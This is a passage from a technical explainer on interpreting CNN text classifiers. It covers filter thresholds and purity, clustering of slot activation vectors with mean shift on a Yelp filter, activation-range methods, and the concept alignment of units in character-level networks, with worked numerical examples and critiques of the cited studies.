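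The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the classifier does as well overall without the values below the thresholds. Accuracy would stay the same even if thresholding corrected twenty predictions and spoiled twenty others. Anyone repeating the test should count how many predictions change, and compare that with how many change when the same number of values are dropped at random. Because the thresholds are fitted to the network's own predictions, they should also come from different texts than the ones used to measure accuracy.

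In *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, Madasu and Rao (2019) changed the pooling step of a network like Kim's so that it kept each filter's second-highest score, or third-highest, and so on. On question and film-review data, accuracy varied with no clear pattern, and they concluded that the size of a score has no apparent connection with its importance. This doesn't refute the use of a threshold, although it seems to, because they compared scores within one text, whereas a threshold compares one filter's scores across texts. The second-highest-scoring n-gram in an enthusiastic review may be nearly as informative as the highest, while the highest in an indifferent review may be uninformative. Also, if they trained a new network for each kind of pooling, the filters could have adapted to it. Their result is still a good reason not to treat the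 highest-scoring n-gram as the only evidence in a text.

### Agreement is not influence

Purity measures how often a filter agrees with the prediction, not how much the filter contributes to it. Suppose a filter detects "refund please" but has output weights of almost zero. Most reviews with that phrase contain other complaints, so other filters lead the network to predict the negative class. The first filter's purity could be 0.95 even though it has almost no effect on the prediction.

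The reverse happens in large networks. Because agreement falls as filters are added, as mentioned earlier, a fixed purity requirement discards more values. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let an odd number $m$ of filters each add +1 or −1 at random, with the sign of the total deciding the class. One filter decides the outcome only when the others cancel out, so it agrees with the result with probability

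$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^m}\binom{m-1}{(m-1)/2}$$

If equally weighted filters each favored one of two classes at random, any one filter would agree with the majority 62 percent of the time with 11 filters and 56 percent with 51. Real filters agree more often because they all respond to the same text. Still, a required agreement rate that suits ten filters may be too high for Kim's 300, and Jacovi and colleagues advise choosing it anew for each model and dataset.

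Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze measure an n-gram's influence directly by setting the pooled values that come from it to zero and checking whether the prediction changes. If the output layer is linear, one can also compute each pooled value's contribution to a class score as $W_{cj}\,p_j$.

In *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) instead applied SHAP to a 150-filter network for electronics reviews. SHAP credits each feature with the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known. For a linear score with independent pooled values, the credit is the output weight times the difference between the pooled value and the filter's average. The ten values in the table average 2.05, so with a weight of 1, the value 4.0 would get a credit of 1.95 and the value 0.4 would get −1.65. A threshold would turn the 0.4 into zero, whereas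 SHAP treats it as missing evidence for the class. That seems reasonable, since a review without praise is a little more likely to be negative.

High purity also gives little information about what a filter detects. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes an imaginary image-network unit that is active for dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If a label's score is the share of active inputs that fit it, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Purity is the same ratio with the predicted class as the label, so a filter can have a purity of 1 whether it responds to one phrase of praise or to five unrelated ones.

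This method assumes that the pooled values feed directly into a linear output layer. If there is a hidden layer in between, a filter no longer has one weight per class, and Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze criticise the method for this. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) offers a way round the problem for hidden layers with ReLU. Each hidden neuron is either on or off for a given text, and the layers after pooling are linear across all texts with the same on-off pattern. Each filter therefore has one weight per class within a pattern, so one could assign it a class identity separately for each pattern.

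There can be many regions; their Yelp network, with 150 filters and 30 hidden neurons, had 621. A penalty on the weights reduced these to six with almost no loss of accuracy. The filters' weights followed much the same pattern in the regions the researchers examined, and they eventually merged all six into one. A network with a plain linear layer then reached 90.84 percent accuracy, compared with 90.67 percent for the penalised one, so the hidden layer was unnecessary on that task. It makes sense to check whether a linear layer does as well before working with regions.

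### Patterns that the threshold removes

The threshold is most likely to mislead the analysis of polysemantic filters, because whether it keeps a pattern depends on the filter's other patterns. For example, a positive filter might have two patterns, X and Y. X always scores 5 and appears in 60 texts, 57 of which the network classifies as positive. Y always scores 3, but other filters usually outweigh it, so the network classifies only one in five of its texts as positive. All remaining texts score below 3, and half of them are positive.

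| Situation | Purity at 5 | Purity at 3 | Outcome at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y in 10 texts | 57/60 = 0.95 | 59/70 = 0.84 | Both patterns pass |
| Y in 40 texts | 57/60 = 0.95 | 65/100 = 0.65 | Only X passes |
| Y in 40 texts, scores of X and Y swapped | 8/40 = 0.20 | 65/100 = 0.65 | Neither passes |

In the second row the filter looks monosemantic, although Y is a common and real detection. Y passes the threshold when it is rare and falls below it when it is frequent, which is the opposite of what an analyst would want. In the third row the filter looks like noise, as filter A could in the correction example. To find the missing patterns, an analyst has to look at the discarded texts, starting with those just below the threshold.

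In image networks, different patterns can occupy different ranges of a unit's scores. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a unit in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A cut-off between the two ranges would make the unit appear to detect only snow and skiing. No one seems to have published a comparable case for text CNNs, but nothing in their design prevents the same behavior.

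### Why not just read the top ten?

The usual shortcut is to label each filter by its k highest-scoring n-grams. Listing them is quick, and the list contains no leftovers as long as the filter detects anything at all, but it doesn't show where the real detections end.

A short list can also narrowly miss a pattern. In the Yelp filter described earlier, the best "go wrong" phrase ranks fourth among the n-grams that Jacovi and colleagues print, with a score 0.02 below the third. Someone who read only the top three would have missed the filter's second pattern.

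Even when two patterns score equally well, a short list of top detections can miss one by chance. If one pattern accounts for a tenth of the detections and the order is random, a list of five misses it 59 percent of the time and a list of ten misses it 35 percent of the time. If that pattern scores slightly lower on average, the lists miss it more often.

Image researchers have found the same weakness. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), labels fitted well for the 0.1 percent of images that activated a unit most, but the top 1 and 5 percent began to include quite different things. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each unit of ResNet-50 separately and measured how much the result changed for each image. The 100 images that activated a unit most, out of 50,000, accounted for 1.5 percent of its total effect, and the top half for 77 percent. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*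 (2024) reports that masking the highest activations in an image network changed predictions about as much as masking lower ranges. The 1.5 and 77 percent figures won't apply to text CNNs, where max-pooling drops most scores and many of the low pooled values are leftovers.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a unit's activations into several ranges and explain each one. For a text filter, one can similarly divide the pooled values into, say, five bands, compute the agreement in each, and read twenty randomly chosen n-grams per band with their surrounding text. If the bands below the threshold contain only fragments such as "looking and offers", the threshold is probably in the right place. If they contain a recognisable family of phrases, that family belongs with the n-grams to be sorted into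 patterns, whatever its purity.

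## Sorting one filter's detections into patterns

Even without the leftovers, a filter may have thousands of detections, and the next step is to sort them into patterns. Unrelated phrases may have the same score, so the scores alone aren't enough. But the words in those phrases often contribute to the score differently, as in the refund filter, so comparing the words' separate contributions can distinguish the phrases.

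### The slot activation vector

A filter's score for an n-gram is a sum with one term per slot, plus the bias. Jacovi and colleagues keep the terms in a list instead of adding them:

$$\mathbf{s}_{ij} = \big(\langle \mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{f}_j^{(1)}\rangle,\; \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(2)}\rangle,\; \dots,\; \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(\ell)}\rangle\big)$$

They call this list the slot activation vector. The refund filter's vector is (4, 1) for "refund please" and (1, 4) for "totally useless". The bias is the same for every n-gram, so it doesn't affect the sorting.

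On a graph with one axis per slot, all word pairs that score 5 lie on the same diagonal line. The score shows which line a pair is on, and the slot activation vector also shows where on the line it is. With a three-word window, the graph has three axes, and the n-grams with a given score lie on a plane.

These vectors take little computation. Each filter needs a table of inner products with a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every slot, which comes to 60,000 inner products for 20,000 words and three slots. After that, computing the vector of any n-gram takes three look-ups. The vectors do lose detail. With the 50-number word vectors that Jacovi and colleagues used, a three-word n-gram consists of 150 numbers, while its slot activation vector has three.

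### How mean shift finds clusters

Many clustering methods require the number of clusters in advance, which is exactly what an analyst doesn't know about a filter. Jacovi and colleagues therefore used mean shift, a method from 1975 that looks for places where data points are dense and makes each density peak a cluster. It works as follows:

1. Centre a ball of fixed radius, called the bandwidth, on one data point.
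2. Average all the data points inside the ball, and move its centre to that average.
3. Repeat until the ball stops moving.
4. Do the same from every other data point, and merge stopping places that nearly coincide. Points whose balls stopped at the same place form a cluster.

The average lies toward the side of the ball where the points are denser, so the ball drifts toward a peak. In symbols, if $N(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of data points within one bandwidth of the centre $\mathbf{x}$, each move is

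$$\mathbf{x} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{|N(\mathbf{x})|}\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in N(\mathbf{x})} \mathbf{s}$$

The Python library scikit-learn, which Jacovi and colleagues' code requires, uses this version in its *MeanShift*. *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (Carreira-Perpiñán, 2015) mostly treats a smoother version, which averages all the data points but gives each a weight of $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the point's distance from the centre and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. A point one bandwidth away has a weight of 0.61, and a point three bandwidths away has almost none.

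### The Yelp filter

The published example is the Yelp filter that detects both "am so grateful" and "go wrong". Jacovi and colleagues listed the slot scores of nine top n-grams and the cluster that mean shift assigned to each. The totals below are sums of the slot scores.

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
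| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 1 |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | 1 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | 1 |
| - super compassionate | 0.51 | 3.17 | 5.01 | 8.69 | 1 |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 | 1 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 2 |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | 2 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |

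Nine points are few enough to run the method by hand. With a bandwidth of 2.5, a ball centered at "go wrong when" also contains the other two "go wrong" phrases. The ball moves to the average of the three, (3.97, 4.12, 1.02). The nearest other phrase, "am so grateful", is 3.45 from the new center, so the ball takes in no new points and stays there.

A ball that starts at "overall very worth" first contains only that phrase, "am so grateful" and "also well worth". When it moves to their average, (2.75, 2.73, 4.17), it takes in the other three phrases of cluster 1, and it stops at (1.76, 2.93, 4.70). The ball that starts at "was super intriguing" never includes "overall very worth", but it stops 0.48 from the first ball's stopping point, close enough for the two to merge and give the published grouping.

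The full analysis covered all the n-grams above the filter's threshold and put 83 percent of them in cluster 1 and 17 percent in cluster 2. Each cluster's centroid serves as its typical slot activation vector. The centroid of cluster 1 is (0.75, 1.97, 2.79), and Jacovi and colleagues describe the cluster's usual phrase as a determiner, an intensifying adverb and a positive word. The centroid of cluster 2 is (2.87, 2.17, 0.12). The middle word contributes about the same in both clusters, but most of the rest of the score comes from the third word in cluster 1 and the first word in cluster 2.

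Max-pooling removes that difference. No threshold on the pooled value could recover it, because "go wrong bringing" scores higher than three of the printed phrases in cluster 1 and lower than the other three. The classifier can work without the distinction because both patterns signal praise.

The centroids also show that "go wrong" is an incomplete label for cluster 2. Any n-gram that begins with those words has 3.97 and 4.12 in its first two slots, but the centroid has only 2.87 and 2.17 there, so the cluster must contain many phrases that begin differently. If the second words of those other phrases contribute zero or more on average, "go wrong" phrases can make up at most 53 percent of the n-grams averaged to form the centroid. The three printed examples all begin with "go wrong", but they come from the top of the cluster, so an analyst should also read a random sample from each cluster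 before labelling it.

### The bandwidth decides how many clusters appear

Mean shift doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, but the bandwidth largely determines that number. The same nine phrases give quite different results at three bandwidth settings.

| Bandwidth | Clusters | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | "overall very worth" and "go wrong when" each stand alone, and the rest form three small groups |
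| 2.5 | 2 | as published |
| 4 | 1 | all nine phrases together |

Jacovi and colleagues don't report their bandwidth. If the user doesn't set one, scikit-learn estimates it from the data. *A comparison of bandwidth selectors for mean shift clustering* (2013) tested several automatic ways of choosing a bandwidth on simulated data and found most of them useful. Carreira-Perpiñán is more cautious, because the bandwidth that gives the best density estimate may not give the best clusters. He recommends trying a range of bandwidths. A peak that persists over much of the range is more likely to matter than one that appears in only a small part of it.

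Lopsided results are also somewhat suspect. *Deconstructing a galaxy* (2018), which applied mean shift to the colours of stars and star clusters, notes that the method tends to produce one large cluster and several small ones, each with 1 to 2 percent of the points. The Yelp filter's smaller cluster has 17 percent, well above that, but a small cluster in another filter could easily be a by-product of the method.

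By default, scikit-learn also assigns points outside every ball to the nearest cluster. Turning this option off gives those points a separate label, which is usually better for reading a filter, because a few odd phrases in a cluster can make a clear pattern look vague. A person still needs to read the output, because "clustering is not an exact science", according to the notes to Jacovi and colleagues' code.

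The evidence that filters are polysemantic is weaker than Jacovi and colleagues (2018) suggest. They write that a single filter "often" detects several families of n-grams, but they show the clusters of only one filter and don't count how many filters had more than one cluster. Such a count would mean little without the clustering bandwidth, because a small enough bandwidth can split almost any filter's detections into several clusters.

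### Why real phrases fall short of the maximum

Jacovi and colleagues looked for several patterns because they found a gap between the scores of naturally occurring and possible n-grams. A naturally occurring n-gram appears in a large corpus, while a possible n-gram is any combination of words from the vocabulary. The best possible n-gram combines the highest-scoring word from each column of the slot table. In one filter of their electronics network, it is "poorly displaying landfill", which scores 10.28. The best phrase that a reviewer wrote was "poorly designed junk", which scores 7.31.

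The average gap was about 30 percent, and it ranged from 18 to 40 percent in the nine printed filters. The best natural phrase always had at least one slot with a low score. In "poorly designed junk", the first word contributes 5.47 and the other two less than 1 each.

They proposed two explanations. A filter may detect several patterns, each of which relies on some slots and barely uses others. Or a slot may serve to rule words out, so the filter works well without a high-scoring word there.

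A simpler explanation is that most word combinations never occur. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, and a corpus of 20 million words contains at most two or three of every million. The highest-scoring sequence in such a small sample will usually score lower than the highest-scoring possible sequence, even if the filter detects only one pattern, or has random weights and detects nothing. Comparing trained filters with untrained ones would show how much of the gap this leaves unexplained, but Jacovi and colleagues report no such comparison. The gap is a good reason to look for several patterns in a filter, but isn't evidence that they exist.

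### Words that a filter rules out

The evidence that slots rule words out is more direct. Another filter from the electronics reviews gives "'m really pleased" a score of 9.50. Replacing "really" with "not" lowers it to 4.24, because "not" contributes −3.40 in the middle slot, where "really" contributes 1.86. In the n-grams that Jacovi and colleagues print for this filter, "not" scores −2.60 in the first slot, −3.40 in the second and −2.49 in the third, so it lowers the total wherever it appears in the window.

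They call low-scoring variants like "'m not pleased" negative n-grams. To find them, they take the top n-grams of each cluster and search the n-grams below the threshold for ones that differ by only a word or so (exactly one word in their printed example). Their published code doesn't include this search, but it is easy to add by blanking out one word of each top phrase, as in "'m … pleased", and looking up every n-gram that fits.

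A variant can score low because it has lost a strong word, or because the new word's score is so negative that it cancels the strong words still present. Only the second case shows that a slot rules something out. To distinguish the two, Jacovi and colleagues remove the negative contribution and check whether the remaining total would pass the threshold.

| N-gram | Slot scores | Total | Total without the negative score |
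|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59, 1.86, 5.05 | 9.50 | no negative score |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59, −3.40, 5.05 | 4.24 | 7.64 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59, 1.86, −1.14 | 3.31 | 4.45 |
| is not good | 2.30, −3.40, 2.80 | 1.70 | 5.10 |

With a threshold of 5, "'m not pleased" would have passed without the penalty for "not", so the filter rules it out. "'m really upset" would have failed anyway, because it lacks a strong word like "pleased". "Is not good" counts as ruled out with a threshold of 5 but not with a threshold of 6, although the penalty is the same. The size of the negative score is therefore worth reporting along with the verdict.

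Some of the gap could also come from filters learning to rule words out. A slot score is an inner product, so weights that give "not" a negative score would give a positive score to a word whose vector points in the opposite direction. Training may shape a slot to penalise negations and, as a side effect, give high scores to words unrelated to the pattern. Those words raise the best possible score without appearing in any detection. Jacovi and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gap comes from this and how much from multiple patterns.

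A phrase that a filter penalises doesn't count as a second pattern. A filter that responds to "really pleased" and penalises "not pleased" may still be monosemantic, but its label needs an exception. Clustering can't reveal the exception, because penalised phrases never pass the threshold.

The Yelp filter shows why the exceptions matter. None of its detections has "not" or "n't" in the first slot. When a reviewer writes "can't go wrong", the network splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", so the window "n't go wrong" doesn't trigger the filter. It responds one word later, once the negation has left the window.

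### Position is not meaning

Slot activation vectors record where the evidence lies in the window and how strong it is, but not what the words mean, so the clusters can differ from the patterns a reader would recognise.

Some clusters merge different meanings. The larger Yelp cluster contains "super compassionate", which praises people, "well worth", which is about value, and "well oiled", presumably from "a well oiled machine". They share a cluster because each has a moderately strong second word and a strong third one. Finding out which aspects of a business the filter responds to would require dividing this cluster further.

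Slot vectors can also separate phrases with similar meanings. Among the top phrases of one electronics filter are "works - perfect" at (1.91, 0.25, 3.62), "works as good" at (1.91, 1.45, 2.08) and "isolation proves invaluable" at (0.39, 1.03, 4.19). A reader would probably group the first two, since both mean that a product works well. But "works - perfect" is 1.95 away from "works as good" and only 1.80 from "isolation proves invaluable". The difference is small. A large bandwidth would put all three phrases in one cluster, but a small one could group "works - perfect" with "isolation proves invaluable" and leave out "works as good".

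The sliding window limits this problem somewhat. A word like "good" in the middle of a review passes through every slot in turn, and max-pooling keeps the window position with the highest total. The same expression therefore tends to appear in the same slots, unless its neighbours make another position score higher.

### Sorting by the words themselves

An alternative is to cluster the concatenated word vectors of each n-gram. This groups words of similar use but doesn't take the filter into account, so two phrases may end up far apart because of a filler word that adds almost nothing to the score. Mean shift is also less practical with 150 numbers per n-gram than with three, because in higher dimensions the running time of scikit-learn's version grows roughly with the square of the number of points. Carreira-Perpiñán describes related methods that work better in high dimensions, but they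 require the user to choose the number of clusters, which mean shift does not.

Another option, between clustering word vectors and clustering slot scores, is to cluster the products that add up to a slot score. Each product is an entry of the word vector times the matching weight, so entries with weights close to zero would have little effect on the clusters. No study seems to have tried this on a text CNN, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

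Suppose a slot has the weights (1, 1), and the vectors of "delicious" and "punctual" are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Both words get a slot score of 4, but their elementwise products with the weights are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the method separates praise for food from praise for staff. Rotating all the vectors and weights by 45 degrees changes no score and no distance between words, so the network behaves exactly as before.

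| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Slot weights | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Vector of "delicious" | (4, 0) | (2.83, 2.83) |
| Vector of "punctual" | (0, 4) | (−2.83, 2.83) |
| Products for "delicious" | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Products for "punctual" | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

After the rotation, the products are identical and no longer separate the two words. The earlier separation depended on the axes of the word vectors, which are largely arbitrary. The slot responds to a single direction, and both words have the same component along it, so the filter doesn't distinguish them. To separate them, an analyst needs information that the filter doesn't use, such as the distance between the word vectors, which is 5.66 before and after the rotation.

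Sorting in two steps therefore seems sensible. Slot activation vectors show which word supplies most of the score in each cluster, and the word vectors of just those words can then divide the cluster by meaning. In the larger Yelp cluster, this would mean comparing "intriguing", "grateful", "worth", "compassionate" and "oiled" while ignoring the words before them. This method is also untested, and it could group words with opposite meanings, because their word vectors can be close together.

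### Sorting by activation range

For transformers, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, sort a neuron's responses by their size. Their method, NeuronLens, starts from texts with known labels, such as news articles marked as business or sport. For each label, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's activations, and assigns to that label the range

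$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one topic while keeping its performance on the others. They trained GPT-2, a transformer, to sort news into four topics, then set half of its neurons to zero for every text. Accuracy fell by an average of 87 percentage points on the target topic and 16 on the others. When they set the same neurons to zero only while their activations were in the target topic's range, accuracy fell by 85 points on the target topic and 6 on the others. Using the ranges thus made the intervention more selective, though the model's confidence in the correct answers on the other topics fell by 22 points, compared with 16 when the neurons were set to zero for every text.

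Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, but in GPT-2 on the news data, 24 percent of the comparisons between two topics showed an overlap of more than 75 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B, a larger transformer, on texts labelled by emotion, the figure was 42 percent. They acknowledge that the method can't fully separate the concepts in a polysemantic neuron. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap also varied in another transformer, Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 for identical activation distributions to 1 for fully separate ones, its neurons averaged between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets.

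The ranges are so wide that some overlap is almost inevitable. If activations follow a normal distribution, a range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean covers about 99 percent of them. Two concepts with the same spread have separate ranges only if their means are more than five standard deviations apart.

Activation ranges would be nearly useless for the Yelp filter because the ranges of its clusters overlap. The printed phrases in the first cluster have totals from 8.65 to 10.01, and those in the second have totals from 7.69 to 9.90. The centroids' totals are also close, at 5.51 and 5.16. Ranges also require labels in advance, but with a text filter the analyst is still trying to find the patterns.

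Sorting by activation ranges would help with a filter that responds strongly to one pattern and weakly to another, like the ResNet-50 unit that detects snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones. But slot activation vectors already contain this information, because their entries add up to the filter's score. If one pattern typically gives (1, 1, 8) and another (1, 1, 4), the two vectors are 4 apart, and mean shift can separate them with a suitable bandwidth. The activation of a neuron deep in a transformer doesn't divide into word scores this way, so its size is one of the few things to sort by.

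## Naming what units detect in deeper networks

Slot activation vectors work because a filter in a one-layer network adds up one amount per word. With a second layer, a unit's activation is no longer such a sum. Suppose a first-layer filter detects "very good". Each word adds 2 to its score, and the bias is −3. The pair gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, but either word next to a neutral one gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. If a second-layer unit multiplies this output by 5, "very good" raises its activation by 5. Deleting either word removes all 5, so the separate effects of the two words add up to 10. An analyst could credit each word with 2.5, but that split is only a convention, and "very" would contribute nothing next to a neutral word.

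Units in deeper layers also cover more text. With windows of three positions, a second-layer unit covers five positions and a tenth-layer unit covers 21, so there are soon too many combinations to sort by slot.

In networks that read characters instead of words, it is hard to tell what a unit detects even in the first layer, because the slot scores belong to letters. If "g" adds 0.8 in the first slot, the unit might detect "good", "goal" or "government". For both these networks and deeper word-based ones, researchers can still feed in text, record the activation, and work out from the results what the unit responds to.

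### From top sentences to concepts

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, named what individual units detect in two kinds of character-level network. VDCNN is a text classifier, and they examined four of its layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. They trained one VDCNN to classify news by topic (AG News), one to classify encyclopedia entries by category (DBpedia) and one to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. ByteNet is a translation network with 15 encoder layers of 1,024 units each, which they trained to translate English into German, French or Czech.

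A unit in these networks is a channel, which produces one activation at every position in the text. Na and colleagues average these activations over the $L$ positions of a sentence $s$:

$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} A_u(s, l)$$

They then label each unit $u$ as follows:

1. Run all training sentences through the network and keep the ten with the highest average activation.
2. Parse these sentences and make every word and phrase in the parse tree a candidate. "John hit the balls" yields its four words, "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence. A second tool adds morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), such as "ball" and "s".
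3. Repeat each candidate $c$ until the text is as long as an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball".
4. Run this replicated text $r_c$ through the network. Its average activation is the degree of alignment, $\mathrm{DoA}_{u,c} = a_u(r_c)$.
5. Keep the three candidates with the highest degree of alignment as the unit's concepts.

One unit received the concepts "legal", "law" and "legislative". Four of the five top sentences printed for it contain one of these words, but the other is "Animal feed must be safe for animal health." The unit may respond to demands for regulation in general, or this sentence may belong to a second pattern. Na and colleagues don't discuss the sentence. The three concepts don't show which explanation is right, because if a unit's four strongest candidates were three legal words and "feed", the procedure would drop "feed".

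Averaging also biases the top ten sentences toward patterns that occur repeatedly or fill much of a sentence. A unit that reaches 10 at one position out of 100 and is zero elsewhere averages 0.1, less than a unit with a constant activation of 0.2. With max-pooling, a single strong match would be enough to rank a sentence highly.

The parser also limits candidates to phrases that form a grammatical unit. "Go wrong when", one of the Yelp filter's top phrases, usually crosses a phrase boundary, so it wouldn't qualify. "Go" and "wrong" would still be separate candidates.

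### Why simpler measures failed

Na and colleagues first tried four measures that were more obvious than feeding the network replicated text, but all four favored long phrases.

Pointwise mutual information compares how often a concept occurs in a unit's top sentences with how often it occurs overall. Suppose "law" appears in eight of the top ten sentences and in 1 percent of all sentences. The ratio is then 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. A seven-word phrase that occurs once in 100,000 sentences, and appears in one of the top ten, gets 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. The logarithm in the full formula doesn't change the order, so any phrase unique to a top sentence scores higher than "law", whatever the unit detects.

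Occlusion measures how far a unit's activation falls when a concept is replaced with meaningless characters. But "hit the ball" contains "hit", so hiding the whole phrase will usually lower the activation at least as much as hiding "hit" alone, even if the unit responds only to "hit".

They also tried averaging a unit's activations over all training sentences that contain a concept, but this favored rare phrases. A phrase that occurs once gets the full activation of its sentence, while the average for "law" includes many sentences with weaker activations. Feeding in a single copy of each concept also failed, because a longer phrase gives the unit more to respond to.

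Repetition solves the problem of length, but Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that the resulting text is often ungrammatical, so the method may pick out neurons that respond to repetition itself. One could check this by also repeating words unrelated to the unit's top sentences. If those texts excite the unit as well, the repetition matters more than the concept. Occlusion could serve as a second check if one compares only candidates of the same length, since its bias comes from differences in length.

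### Selectivity

To test the labels, Na and colleagues compare the unit's average activation on texts with its concepts, $\mu_+$, with its average on training sentences without any of them, $\mu_-$. They divide the difference by the distance between the unit's lowest and highest activations on the training sentences, $a_u^{\min}$ and $a_u^{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{a_u^{\max} - a_u^{\min}}$$

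For $\mu_+$ they used replicated concepts, single copies of the concepts, training sentences that include a concept, and random training sentences. On every dataset, average selectivity was highest for replicated concepts, lower for single copies and for training sentences that include a concept, and close to zero for random sentences. Keeping one, five or ten concepts per unit instead of three barely changed this order.

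The first result was expected because the concepts are the candidates that scored highest when replicated. The scores for natural sentences are better evidence because the concept appears among other words, as it does in use.

Even perfect selectivity doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic. Suppose a training set has 100 sentences, of which five contain legal words, five others contain food words, and 90 contain neither. One unit has an activation of 8 on the legal sentences and 1 on all others. A second unit has an activation of 8 on both the legal and the food sentences, and 1 on the rest. If $\mu_+$ is computed from natural sentences, their selectivities are as follows.

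| Unit and its concepts | $\mu_+$ | $\mu_-$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to legal words only, labelled "legal" | 8 | 1 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Responds to legal and food words, labelled "legal" | 8 | 1.37 | 6.63/7 = 0.95 |
| Responds to legal and food words, labelled with both | 8 | 1 | 7/7 = 1.00 |

Leaving the food pattern out of the label lowers the score by only 0.05, because food sentences are a small share of the sentences without legal words. If the label includes both patterns, the mixed unit scores as well as the pure one.

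### What "interpretable" means here

The best-known figure from this work is that more than 90 percent of units were interpretable, in every layer and on every dataset. By the definition in the appendix to *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts*, a unit is interpretable if its best replicated candidate activates it more than any training sentence does:

$$\max_{c} a_u(r_c) > a_u^{\max}$$

A unit that averages over positions can pass this test easily. Suppose it gives 10 at each occurrence of "law" and 0 at every other word. Its average is then 0.5 for a 20-word sentence with one "law", but 10 for a text that only repeats "law". The unit would pass just as easily if it also gave 10 to "goal", "recipe" and "Tuesday", because the criterion requires only that some concept drives the unit strongly, even if others do too.

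It can also reject a unit with a single clear pattern. The top sentences of one rejected unit had many commas. Na and colleagues explain that punctuation patterns are hard to detect because their candidates include only morphemes, words and phrases. Another rejected unit had no visible pattern.

Na and colleagues conclude that units respond to specific concepts "rather than responding to arbitrary and uninterpretable patterns". This is compatible with what Jacovi and colleagues found in one-layer networks, because a filter that detects both "am so grateful" and "go wrong" is not arbitrary, and each of its patterns is easy to describe.

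### Which concepts get units

Some concepts were among the top three for many units, and others for none. In the last layer of the AG News classifier, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training data. It had a correlation of 0.492 with the concept's effect on the loss, which is the average rise in prediction error when meaningless characters replace the concept. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

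Na and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learns to identify frequent and useful concepts. That is plausible, but the method produces part of the first correlation. A concept can be aligned to a unit only if it occurs in one of the unit's top ten sentences. If those sentences were chosen at random, a word found in 5 percent of sentences would be a candidate for 40 percent of units, while a word found in 0.1 percent of sentences would be a candidate for only 1 percent.

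The second correlation is not independent of the first, because the effect on the loss is averaged over all sentences, and sentences without the concept contribute zero. If removing a word found in 10 percent of sentences raises the loss by 0.1 each time, its average effect is 0.01. A word found in 1 percent of sentences would have an average effect of only 0.005, even if removing it raised the loss by 0.5 each time. Measuring the effect per occurrence would separate importance from frequency.

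### Broad units or mixed units?

The strongest evidence against widespread mixing is that a unit's three concepts are often related. One ByteNet unit had "what", "who" and "where", and another had "sure", "know" and "aware". A first-layer VDCNN unit had the years 1999, 1969 and 1992. The procedure scores each candidate separately, regardless of its similarity to the others, so unrelated words could easily have scored highest. Such units seem to have one broad meaning, like the detector of disparaging remarks in Kalchbrenner and colleagues' work.

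A unit may detect a meaning broader than any word in the text. For one unit in the last layer of the Yelp classifier, each concept occurred in only one of the top sentences, but the concepts included "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". Na and colleagues say that the unit detects a general tone, which their method captures only indirectly, through phrases that express it.

Na and colleagues also took the 30 concepts aligned with the most units in a network's last layer, arranged them by the similarity of their word vectors, and counted how often each pair shared a unit. Similar concepts shared units more often in classifiers than in translation networks. This difference was clearest in the DBpedia and AG News classifiers. They suggest that a classifier benefits from grouping concepts that indicate the same class, whereas a translation network has to turn each concept into a different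 word.

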